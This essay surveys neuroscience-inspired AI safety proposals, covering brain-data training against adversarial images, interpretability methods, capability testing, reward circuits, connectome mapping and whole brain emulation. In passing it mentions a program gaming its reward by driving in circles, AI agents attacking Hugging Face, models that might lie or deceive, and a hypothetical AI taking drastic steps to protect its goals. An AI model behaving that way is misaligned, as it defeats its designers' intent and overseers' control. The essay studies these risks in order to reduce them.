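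The proposals address different safety problems. Robustness means that a system behaves safely on inputs unlike those in its training. Specification means giving a system the right goal, so that it does what people mean and not merely what they say. Assurance means that people can check that a system works as intended. The proposals marked "simulation" would copy a human or animal mind, in the hope that the copy would include whatever makes people safe.

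| Proposal | Safety problem | View of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model the senses closely enough to copy their robustness | Robustness | Feasible now for some visual areas in mice and monkeys, speculative for humans |
| Simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings of its activity and behaviour | Simulation | Considerable progress likely within a few years, but hard to say whether the result would be safer than ordinary AI |
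| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron from its wiring | Simulation | Very difficult, and dependent on breakthroughs in measurement |
| Build AI from explicit models of human thought | Simulation, assurance | Within reach of today's technology, but expensive in data, computing and engineering |
| Train existing AI further on human brain data | Specification, robustness | Promising for vision, with little work so far on language |
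| Train AI through stages that resemble evolution | Specification | Ambitious, and in need of testing at each stage |
| Infer the goals and rewards that the brain uses | Specification | Promising, but present methods cannot single out the right answer |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance | Already useful, though AI researchers may have absorbed many of the insights |

Most of these verdicts are about whether scientists could carry out the proposal. It is harder to judge whether doing so would make AI safer, and the answer differs a good deal between vision, interpretability and rewards.

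### Training a vision model on a mouse's brain

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition network confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Attackers can exploit similar weaknesses in language models, and even in KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level. Human vision copes well with such changes to images, so researchers have tried to make networks harder to fool by training them to represent images more as a brain does.

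In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. Neurons respond a little differently each time, so the researchers used a model of the responses to filter out some of this noise. They then calculated how similar the mice's responses to different photographs were. The measure, cosine similarity, is:

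similarity = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* and *b* list the neurons' responses to the two photographs, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose two neurons fired 3 and 4 times for one photograph and 4 and 3 times for the other. The similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If one neuron had fired only for the first photograph and the other only for the second, the similarity would be 0.

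Finally, the researchers trained a network to label pictures correctly while also matching the mice's similarities. In outline, training reduced this quantity:

total error = labelling error + *λ* × mismatch with the mice

The number *λ* sets how much weight the mouse data gets in training. When the researchers added random noise to the test pictures, the network trained with mouse data was 22.5% more accurate than the same network trained without it. A larger network, which had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, gained 12.9%. The mice didn't know the labels, so their data can only have improved how the network represents pictures.

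Brain data also seems to help networks withstand deliberate attacks, which are a harder test than random noise. Another team used recordings from 188 neurons in a part of the macaque cortex that helps to recognise objects. Their network became 20.9% more accurate under a weak attack, and 11.1% more accurate when the pictures were of a different type from those the monkeys had seen.

These experiments compared brain-trained networks only with networks that had no other defence. Engineers already have a fairly good defence, adversarial training, in which they alter pictures to fool the network and then train it on those pictures with the correct labels. Mineault and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. They built a small network that was hard to fool, as a stand-in for the brain, and trained other networks to imitate its internal activity. With the least training data, an undefended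 network got 45% of the attacked examples right. Imitating the stand-in raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Using both methods added at most one more percentage point, and engineers could probably gain as much by doubling the computing power.

In a similar simulation with photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the stand-in's activity. This is a problem because real neurons are always noisy. Better models of neurons would filter out more of the noise, and they seem to be within reach. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a model could capture 80% of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses after 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, or 26 hours in a higher visual area of the macaque. A recording session usually lasts no more than 3 or 4 hours.

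Researchers also have to weigh brain data against what they could learn by asking people. In one project that relied on asking, researchers collected people's judgements about which pictures in a set of three were most alike. They trained a model on these judgements to produce many more, then trained vision networks on the model's output. The networks became better at learning from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar pictures. Speech also conveys information faster, at about 39 bits per second, compared with about 13 for the best brain implant in the survey's comparison and about 7 for the best result from a brain scanner. Brain data is therefore worth collecting mainly when it reveals something people can't or won't report, such as how a driver senses an accident coming or whether someone means what he says.

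The evidence is weaker for language models, the systems most safety researchers now worry about. Researchers have trained speech-recognition models further on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning. Another group trained large language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no difference, but it had little data, so the result is not conclusive. Still, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear case in which training on brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

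Even completely solving vision would address only a small part of long-term AI risk. For example, image misclassification did not cause the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### Interpreting AI with a neuroscientist's tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. If they succeed, they might be able to tell whether a model that gives a false answer lacks the information, is repeating someone else's mistake or is lying. Neuroscientists have faced much the same problem with brains for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed a good deal from them.

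Visual neuroscientists often show an animal lines at many angles and plot how strongly a neuron responds to each, which gives the neuron's tuning curve. Researchers have done the same with an image-recognition network:

1. They generated the picture that most excited each unit, and looked at which photographs excited it most. Some units seemed to detect curves.
2. They drew curves at many angles and with different amounts of bend, and measured each unit's response. This revealed a family of units that preferred curves at different angles.
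3. They traced the connections leading to those units and worked out how simpler detectors combined to produce the response.
4. They built a circuit by hand, with connection strengths they had chosen themselves, and it behaved much like the one the network had learned.

The last step is good evidence that they had understood the circuit, and neuroscientists can seldom do anything like it with a brain.

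This approach runs into trouble with language models, because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of how many units have a single clear meaning range from none to 35%. Neuroscientists have found similarly mixed responses in the brain, and many now study patterns across whole populations of neurons instead. AI researchers have made the same move with the sparse autoencoder, which resembles a method that neuroscientists developed in the 1990s. It describes the network's activity at one moment, *x*, as a mixture of patterns:

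*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *d* is a pattern of activity across many units, and each *f*, which is never negative, measures how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers train the autoencoder to reduce:

reconstruction error + *λ* × (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The second part penalises the use of many patterns at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with only a few, much as a musician might describe a chord by its notes. People can often say what a pattern represents. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. In principle, they could also weaken a pattern for flattery or deception.

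Later results have been mixed. In March 2025 Anthropic used a related method to study how one of its models writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model activated words that might end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The experiment, which resembles a neuroscientist silencing a group of neurons, revealed a plan that was not visible in the text. In the same month, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and decided to give work on the autoencoders lower priority.

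Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have taken most of what they need from neuroscience. Many neuroscience methods were designed to handle noise and the thousands of neurons that nobody could record, but AI researchers can measure every unit in a network exactly, change any connection and run the same input again. Other methods suit networks with many loops, which transformers lack. Mineault and colleagues would still like AI researchers to try techniques from the study of connectomes, and to build networks from separate modules that are easier to inspect. But they think the less explored opportunity is for neuroscientists to borrow from AI.

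Brain research has already helped with AI safety, through ideas that AI researchers now use and develop on their own. This supports having funded neuroscience in the past, but it gives AI researchers little reason to wait for more neuroscience, since they can try the remaining methods now.

### Testing AI as psychologists test people

The study of human minds also offers ways to test AI from the outside. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew on psychology and neuroscience to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. The work comes from Google DeepMind. Eight of the faculties are basic:

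- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Burnell and colleagues propose to test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private, so that no company can train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Researchers would then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

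The result is a profile instead of a single score. If a system outperforms 99% of people at reasoning but only 10% at learning, an average would hide the difference. Mitchell calls this unevenness jagged intelligence, and a profile would show where a system is strong and where it is weak. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Better tests of learning would be especially useful, because much of Bouchard's case against early AGI rests on how badly AI learns.

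Tests of this kind can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues recommended studying tasks at which people greatly outperform AI, and gave the first ARC puzzles as an example. AI systems have since caught up on those puzzles and many of the later ARC games. Bouchard's doubt about giving IQ tests to machines also applies here, since a machine might pass a memory test by a trick that fails on an ordinary shopping list. Burnell and colleagues propose varying the format of the tasks to reduce this problem, but accept that some uncertainty will remain.

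Like the control experiments that Mitchell recommends, the method Burnell and colleagues propose needs no theory of intelligence, because it measures what a system can do, not how it does it. This also limits what researchers can learn from the tests about danger, since a good nurse and a good con artist could both get an excellent score in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues recognise the need to measure what a system tends to do as well, including how willing it is to take risks and how well its values match people's, but they leave that to other work.

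### Where a brain's motives come from

A mind tends to act largely according to what it finds rewarding. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose the reward, and they can choose badly, as they did with the program that drove in circles collecting points. Evolution shaped what animals find rewarding, and on the whole animals look after their young and get along with their group. If scientists knew how evolution produced this behavior, engineers might be able to use the same approach in AI.

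Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies reflexes, drives and rewards, and genes fix most of its wiring. On this view, a squirrel and a child have much the same learning subsystem, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its steering subsystem makes acorns interesting, while the child learns to talk and make friends because the child's steering subsystem makes faces and voices interesting.

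An animal rewarded only for surviving or reproducing would get the reward too late to learn much from it. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, evolution instead supplied many intermediate rewards, such as those for food, warmth, play and exploration. The essay's author is sympathetic to Byrnes, having argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

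Social motives are harder to explain. A scientist who makes a foolish mistake in front of a colleague she admires will probably feel ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no idea what a scientist is. Genes cannot have specified in advance which neurons in her cortex would come to represent her colleague. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples:

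1. When someone tickles a baby, the steering subsystem detects a slight danger with no sign of serious trouble, and the baby laughs.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
3. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. As the child learns more about the world, the Thought Assessor comes to respond to subtler cases of harmless danger, such as a joke or a mildly embarrassing remark.
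5. The steering subsystem can respond to this prediction as it once responded to tickling, and its response then trains the learning subsystem further.

Shame, pride and sympathy might develop in a similar way. Byrnes thinks there could be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each linked to a different inborn signal.

Several findings fit the theory. In 2023, Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and colleagues published an atlas of cell types in the mouse brain, and found a disproportionate number of them in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the cortex is a general learning machine made of a few repeated parts, while the steering subsystem contains many specialised instincts. But these regions also help control breathing, body temperature and hormones. They might need many cell types for those jobs alone, so the variety is weak evidence that they train the rest of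 the brain.

Experiments on particular circuits provide more direct evidence. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the mouse to socialise more when it has company again. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. These experiments show that the hypothalamus contains social drives, as Byrnes's theory requires, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist.

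Songbirds provide some evidence for rewards that depend on learned knowledge. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons become more active when a note matches the memory better than expected, and less active when the match is worse. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these signals fade, as if practice were over. Genes cannot contain the particular song, so the bird must be computing a reward from something it has learned. But according to Asterisk, Byrnes's theory is far from confirmed in its details, and testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

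### Working out what the brain rewards

Engineers could use this idea only if scientists worked out what the inborn rewards are. Neuroscientists know a great deal about how animals learn from rewards such as a sip of juice, but Mineault and colleagues found surprisingly little research on how the brain determines what counts as rewarding. They discuss several ways to find out.

One is to calculate the reward from the activity of dopamine neurons. If these neurons signal the error *δ* in temporal difference learning, scientists can rearrange the formula to find the reward *r*:

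*r* = *δ* + *V*(last situation) − *γV*(next situation)

Suppose *γ* is 0.9, an animal valued its last situation at 5 and values the next at 6, and its dopamine neurons signal an error of 1.6. The reward was then 1.6 + 5 − 0.9 × 6, or 1.2. But nobody can read the animal's estimates of value directly, and if it actually valued the next situation at 7, the reward was only 0.3. Dopamine neurons also differ in what they signal, and water is worth much less to an animal that has just drunk.

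Scientists can also try to infer rewards from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. However, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A woman who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, or she may be full, late or on a diet. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining behaviour with brain recordings to rule out some explanations, but few researchers have tried this.

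A broader approach is to train networks with different goals and see which ends up most like a brain. This has worked badly as a way of identifying the brain's own goals. Across nine vision datasets, the match between networks and brains had barely improved in six years. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts. A network can evidently resemble the brain without sharing its goal, since the listeners spoke only English and were presumably not translating from German.

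### Whether human motives are worth copying

People fight wars, favour their own group and deceive each other, so an AI with human motives might be very dangerous. Byrnes agrees, as do Mineault and colleagues, and both want to copy the human mind only in part. Byrnes would find the drives behind kindness and cooperation, edit them and leave out the rest. Mineault and colleagues want to keep the useful properties of human minds and discard aggression and the desire for power.

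This may be difficult because one drive can have both good and bad effects. Byrnes himself thinks people's desire for approval leads them to uphold social norms and also to compete for status. An engineer who removed this desire from an AI to stop it from competing for status might also remove its respect for norms. People also behave well partly because of their circumstances. Most people need help from others, are no stronger than their neighbours and would go to prison for serious crimes. An AI with superhuman abilities might have none of these reasons to behave well, and the history of absolute rulers suggests that ordinary human motives are not enough without them.

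But human motives are worth studying, even if they aren't perfectly safe, as long as they suggest something better than the rewards engineers would otherwise use. If, as Ngo's point about sociopaths suggests, a person can be intelligent and lack concern for others, then something other than intelligence gives most people that concern, and knowing what it is would be very useful.

Mineault and colleagues give a simple example of a lesson from biology. Many human drives, such as thirst, fade once satisfied. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including people. An AI whose desire faded after the first thousand would have less reason to make more. That would probably help, though an AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips might still do drastic things to stop anyone from taking them.

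It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Byrnes expects them to fall short of general intelligence, and thinks engineers will eventually adopt a design more like the brain's, with continual learning and a separate source of rewards. Asterisk concedes that if language models succeed without such a design, his theory would contribute little to AI safety. That may slightly understate the theory's relevance. Companies also use rewards to train language models, so a general lesson about choosing rewards could apply to them, though the details of a mouse's hypothalamus probably would not. Asterisk adds that even if researchers perfectly understood how the human brain steers itself, they might not know how to steer a superintelligence.

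### A proposal to map the reward circuits

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Marblestone and Payne asked the US Congress to fund complete connectomes of five small mammals with different social instincts: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies with a somewhat ant-like division of labour. If the same reward circuit appeared in all five brains, it would probably be basic to mammals. A circuit found only in the vole might be involved in its attachment to its mate.

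The project would cost $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year through the National Science Foundation. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for staff, supplies and computing. A temporary non-profit organisation would do the work and make the results public.

| Year | What the project would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes, a tested way of preparing tissue, and public images of a pilot sample of about 10 cubic millimetres |
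| 2 | A complete connectome of the male mouse, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled |
| 3 | Labelled reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event where AI safety researchers look for circuits that steer behaviour |
| 5 | Final data for all five brains, access to the facility for other scientists, and a workshop on applications |

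The second year looks optimistic. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so the project would have to go from 2% of a brain to a whole one in about a year. The published connectome of mouse cortex that Mineault and colleagues cite covers one cubic millimetre.

The main obstacle has been proofreading, because people have to correct the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images. This took 33 person-years for the adult fruit fly's brain. Marblestone and Payne say that a mouse brain would take hundreds of person-years by the usual method, while the survey by Mineault and colleagues, which they co-wrote, cites an estimate of 300,000 to a million. On either figure, the budget depends on a newer method called barcoding. Scientists give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which appears under a microscope as a colour code, so software can recognise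 the same neuron in different places. Marblestone and Payne think a connectome that might once have cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million. They have an interest in the answer, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops the method, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind it.

Even if the maps arrived on time, scientists would have only one vole, so they could not tell at first whether an unusual circuit was typical of the species or unique to that animal. The two mice would help a little, but they differ in sex, so any difference between them could reflect either sex or individual variation. Follow-up experiments on living voles could settle the matter, and a map would at least show scientists where to look.

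A connectome also leaves out things that a reward circuit may depend on. It shows which neurons connect, but often not how strongly or how the connections change with learning. Some chemical signals travel outside these connections. In the worm *C. elegans*, such signals make activity spread differently than one would predict from the wiring, and nobody knows how much this matters in larger animals. The hypothalamus uses many of these signals, so its function may be among the harder ones to infer from wiring.

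The project is a long shot as AI safety research, though none of this makes it a poor one for neuroscience. Scientists would have to finish the maps, find the circuits that produce social rewards, work out what those circuits compute and express it in a form that engineers could use. The answer would then have to be relevant to the AI that engineers were building. If the project had started at the beginning of 2027, the maps would be complete at the end of 2031, less than a year before the Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI system, and most of the other steps would still remain.

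## Whether brain research also speeds up dangerous AI

Maps of five mammals' brains would show the cortex as well as the reward circuits. Safety researchers could search them for the source of a vole's attachment to its mate, and AI companies could search the same public data for clues to how a vole learns. If Gopnik was right that people's ignorance about the mind protects them from AI, brain research could remove that protection. The more engineers need a science of the mind to build dangerous AI, the more dangerous it is to speed that science up. This is awkward for anyone who thinks risk research can wait because engineers can't build dangerous AI without that science.

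### Why the order of discoveries matters

Surgeons began to use ether in 1846, about twenty years before Joseph Lister published his antiseptic methods. Once ether spared patients the pain, surgeons attempted longer and more ambitious operations, and many of the patients died of infection. Both discoveries were good, but it would have been better if antiseptics had come first.

People who favour differential progress want to advance knowledge that reduces risk ahead of knowledge that increases it. This can make sense even if nobody can prevent the dangerous knowledge from arriving, as long as funders can affect what arrives first, or how long people live with a danger before they learn to control it.

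Suppose, for example, that engineers could build a very powerful AI once they knew how the cortex learns, but could make it care about people only if they also knew how inborn drives work.

| Project | How the cortex learns | How inborn drives work | Dangerous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new project | 2045 | 2055 | 10 years |
| Study the cortex | 2040 | 2054 | 14 years |
| Map the reward circuits | 2044 | 2047 | 3 years |

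Studying the cortex is bad for safety in this example. Mapping the reward circuits shortens the dangerous gap by seven years, but it brings the powerful AI forward by one year, so everyone else working on safety has one year less. Whether the mapping improves safety overall depends on how much they would have achieved in that year.

### Byrnes's argument for mapping connectomes

In 2023 Byrnes applied this reasoning to connectomics, the science of mapping connectomes. He argued roughly as follows:

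1. The learning subsystem contains the methods that make people intelligent. Once engineers understand these methods, they will almost immediately start building AI that surpasses people.
2. The steering subsystem contains the drives behind friendship and morality. Engineers may one day have to design drives for an AI, and it would help them to know how the human ones work.
3. So scientists should work out the drives first and the learning methods later, ideally much later.
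4. Neuroscience is heading for the opposite order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem. It is probably also the easier one to understand, since the cortex is so uniform.
5. Better connectomes would help scientists understand the drives much more than the learning methods.
6. So mapping connectomes is good for safety.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. A map of an adult's cortex mainly shows what the person has learned, so an engineer who had it would be like someone with a finished language model but not the program that trained it. But genes fix most of the steering subsystem's wiring, so a map of it would show the mechanism itself.

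Byrnes added a practical reason in a discussion under the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate they would need several hundred years to finish. They also tend to choose circuits that matter for a well-known disease, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. A connectome could help them decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't reveal by itself which neurons produce compassion.

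### Where the argument could fail

Byrnes again relies on the disputed idea that the cortex is fairly uniform. If it is, the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that scientists have already mapped may show most of what wiring can reveal about how the cortex learns, and a map of the whole brain would add little. If the cortex instead contains many specialised circuits, engineers would learn a lot from a whole-brain map, but the cortex would also be harder to copy, so the danger would be further away.

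A single map shows a brain at one moment, but scientists can make several. They already have about ten complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, taken at five stages of development. If mapping a mouse brain became cheap, they could compare young mice with old ones, or trained mice with untrained ones, to look for the rules by which connections change. Mapping destroys the brain, so each map would come from a different animal, and that would make the rules harder to find. Cheap mapping would still make these comparisons much more practical, and Byrnes's argument for connectomics depends on making mapping cheap.

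The critic also suggests that human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex to give AI developers new ideas. Byrnes replies that a huge project is unlikely to find anything about a small patch of cortex that a laboratory with a small grant hasn't already measured. He thinks most of the information the critic wants to keep obscure is already public.

Even if connectomes mainly help with drives, they may come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. An engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the first map of an adult fly's brain told him that even a mouse connectome within a decade would be somewhat optimistic, and that AGI would probably come well before anyone emulated a human brain. Byrnes answered that he had only called the dates possible. In the later discussion he spoke of a basic human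 connectome in 2040, or 2050 and beyond if money was short or the technology difficult.

The deepest disagreement between Byrnes and the critic is about how to treat small risks. The critic points out that many people in AI safety have accepted speeding up AI slightly in exchange for better safety research. The critic thinks the results have been bad, and that funders couldn't tell the good projects from the harmful ones in advance. The critic compares them to a buyer on a used car lot who should shop elsewhere, because the lot probably has a good deal but the buyer can't recognise it.

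Byrnes shares some of this suspicion. He says that almost everyone he can think of who is doing the most dangerous kind of AI research presents it as safety work, usually sincerely. But he thinks people still have to examine each argument, and he suggests asking whether anyone will need the finding to build AGI. If so, someone will discover it before AGI arrives even without safety researchers' help, and publishing it early only gives everyone less time. If not, it might never be discovered unless safety researchers do it. Byrnes puts reward design in this second category because engineers can build a powerful learning machine with almost any reward.

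This test separates some of the proposals that Mineault and colleagues survey. Companies have their own reasons to develop vision systems that cope with noisy pictures, such as making driverless cars, but less reason to find out why voles form lasting attachments. Interpretability is harder to classify because seeing how a model plans may help a researcher detect deception but may also help them improve the model's planning.

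The critic accepts that research on rewards is probably safe and worth doing, but doubts that it will solve the problem. A very intelligent machine might examine and change its own goals. To know which goals would survive this, researchers may need to understand how intelligence works, and the critic wants to keep that knowledge from AI companies. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high. People leave the world to their children without proof of what they will do with it, and try to raise them to have good dispositions. The critic answers that children are human and so mostly share human values from the start, whereas engineers would have to create those values in a machine.

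The two also disagree about how far away AGI is. The critic thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and, as an illustration, wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years below 50%, and doubts that anyone can hold back basic research for long. He thinks the benefit required to justify speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite". That seems right as a principle, though both could accept it and still reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

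### The case for whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the hardest case because success could do a great deal for safety, while the research needed to achieve it might be especially dangerous. An emulation has to reproduce the brain processes behind a person's behavior, not just imitate the behavior. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like that person, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the person would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

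Emulations appeal on safety grounds because people would know roughly what they were getting. An emulation of a kind and fairly clever person should be much like that person, whereas a new kind of AI might have strange goals and unknown abilities. If computers could run many copies of a good researcher at high speed, the copies might do centuries of work on alignment in a few years. Governments could also, in principle, allow emulations and ban every other kind of AGI.

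Salamon and Shulman made an early version of this case in *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*. They didn't expect a world of emulations to be stable for long, since emulations could build other kinds of AI. They thought emulations might help build those systems safely, and asked whether people could deliberately make emulation come first.

*Whole brain emulation*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, suggests that emulations may be easier to interpret than other AI because people have so much experience of human minds. But it warns that emulated people who never age could lock in their values for a very long time, and in the worst case keep a totalitarian government in power. The guide takes no firm view on whether speeding up the technology would be good overall. Another risk is that a person who is trustworthy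 in ordinary life might become less so after being copied a thousand times and given the power to edit his own mind.

The emulation must also be accurate in the right places. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that if scientists understood the cortex but not the steering subsystem, they might produce emulations as clever as the original people but with the wrong drives. Even small errors could matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person who has taken a drug for years. Friends would still recognise the person, but their emotions and personality might have changed. The memo concludes that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI.

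### How far emulation has got

Scientists have mapped the wiring of small animals much more successfully than they have modelled how the animals use it. The table draws on the 2025 report and the 2026 memo, except for the fly's neuron count, which comes from the newer Janelia map.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic movements, but don't learn |
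| Fruit fly | About 166,700 | The male central nervous system and the female brain | Predict responses in some circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, or under a millionth of the brain | Tests of computing power with greatly simplified neurons |

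Even these figures overstate how completely the brains of larger animals have been mapped. The mapped piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully proofread only 104 of them. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of the worm. Eon's announcement of an emulated fly, made without releasing the new part of the work, doesn't change this much.

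The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Marblestone and Payne hope a mouse connectome could soon cost $30 million, or about 43 cents per neuron.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The proofreading estimate may already be too high, since better software has cut that cost to about that of imaging, according to the 2025 report.

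A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse brain. The memo estimates that scanning one with today's electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years, or 190 years with a thousand microscopes, and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. Scientists swell the tissue with a gel until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they can also label different proteins. Nobody has yet combined the best existing tissue preparation with the fastest existing optics, but doing so might allow 16,000 microscopes to scan a human brain in one year for about $4 billion.

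Even a perfect scan would not show how the brain changes as it learns. To find out, scientists would like to watch the same synapses over hours or days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. According to the memo, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need. Most current models keep every connection fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could never form a new memory.

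According to the memo, Schons optimistically guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Eon's aim of emulating a mouse within two years looks very ambitious by comparison. Even a human emulation in the late 2040s would come after the Metaculus date for the first general AI system and close to the median dates given by superforecasters and experts.

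More money might speed this up. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. According to the memo, spending on the scale of today's AI industry would bring the dates forward, but is unlikely before AGI arrives. The memo estimates that emulation would take at least about another year after AGI, because even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for neurons to grow and for chemicals to soak through tissue.

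If someone did produce an emulation, it would be expensive to run. The memo estimates a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to five times the speed of a human brain. At top speed, each hour of the emulated person's thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000. This weakens the case for expecting thousands of cheap emulated researchers to work on alignment, though a few might still be worth the money if people trusted them more than any AI.

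### The danger of getting halfway

The critic of emulation research thinks a finished emulation might well save humanity, but worries about the steps needed to build one. Scientists would first have to learn to reproduce parts of the brain, and AI companies could use those parts. For example, a team might work out the rule by which a single neuron changes over several days. That would be only a small step towards emulating a person, but an AI company could build the rule into an artificial network and train it with a vast amount of computing power. The resulting system would have some of the brain's power without a person's values.

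Scientists would need to get many features of the brain right, and some are much easier to study than others. So the critic expects progress to be gradual and most projects to stall partway. In the critic's view, solving nearly all the problems would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would do harm.

How bad this makes the research depends on the odds. Let *s* be the probability that a project reaches a true emulation in time to be useful, *B* the good this would do, and *H* the harm if the project stalls partway. The project is worth starting if:

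*sB* > (1 − *s*)*H*

If success would be ten times as good as stalling would be bad, the project needs a chance of success above 1 in 11, or about 9%. On Schons's dates, a project started now seems very unlikely to have that chance unless AGI comes late. But if AI companies would gain hardly anything from a partial emulation, *H* is very small, and even a project with a much lower chance of success might be worth funding.

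To avoid the harm, supporters of emulation have suggested that scientists fill the gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it behaves correctly. The critic replies that such training makes the emulation less human. It might act just like the person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift as learning rules that no human brain uses took over. Another suggestion is to reproduce only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower changes involved in learning. That would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model but also remove most of the model's value. The critic thinks an emulated person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

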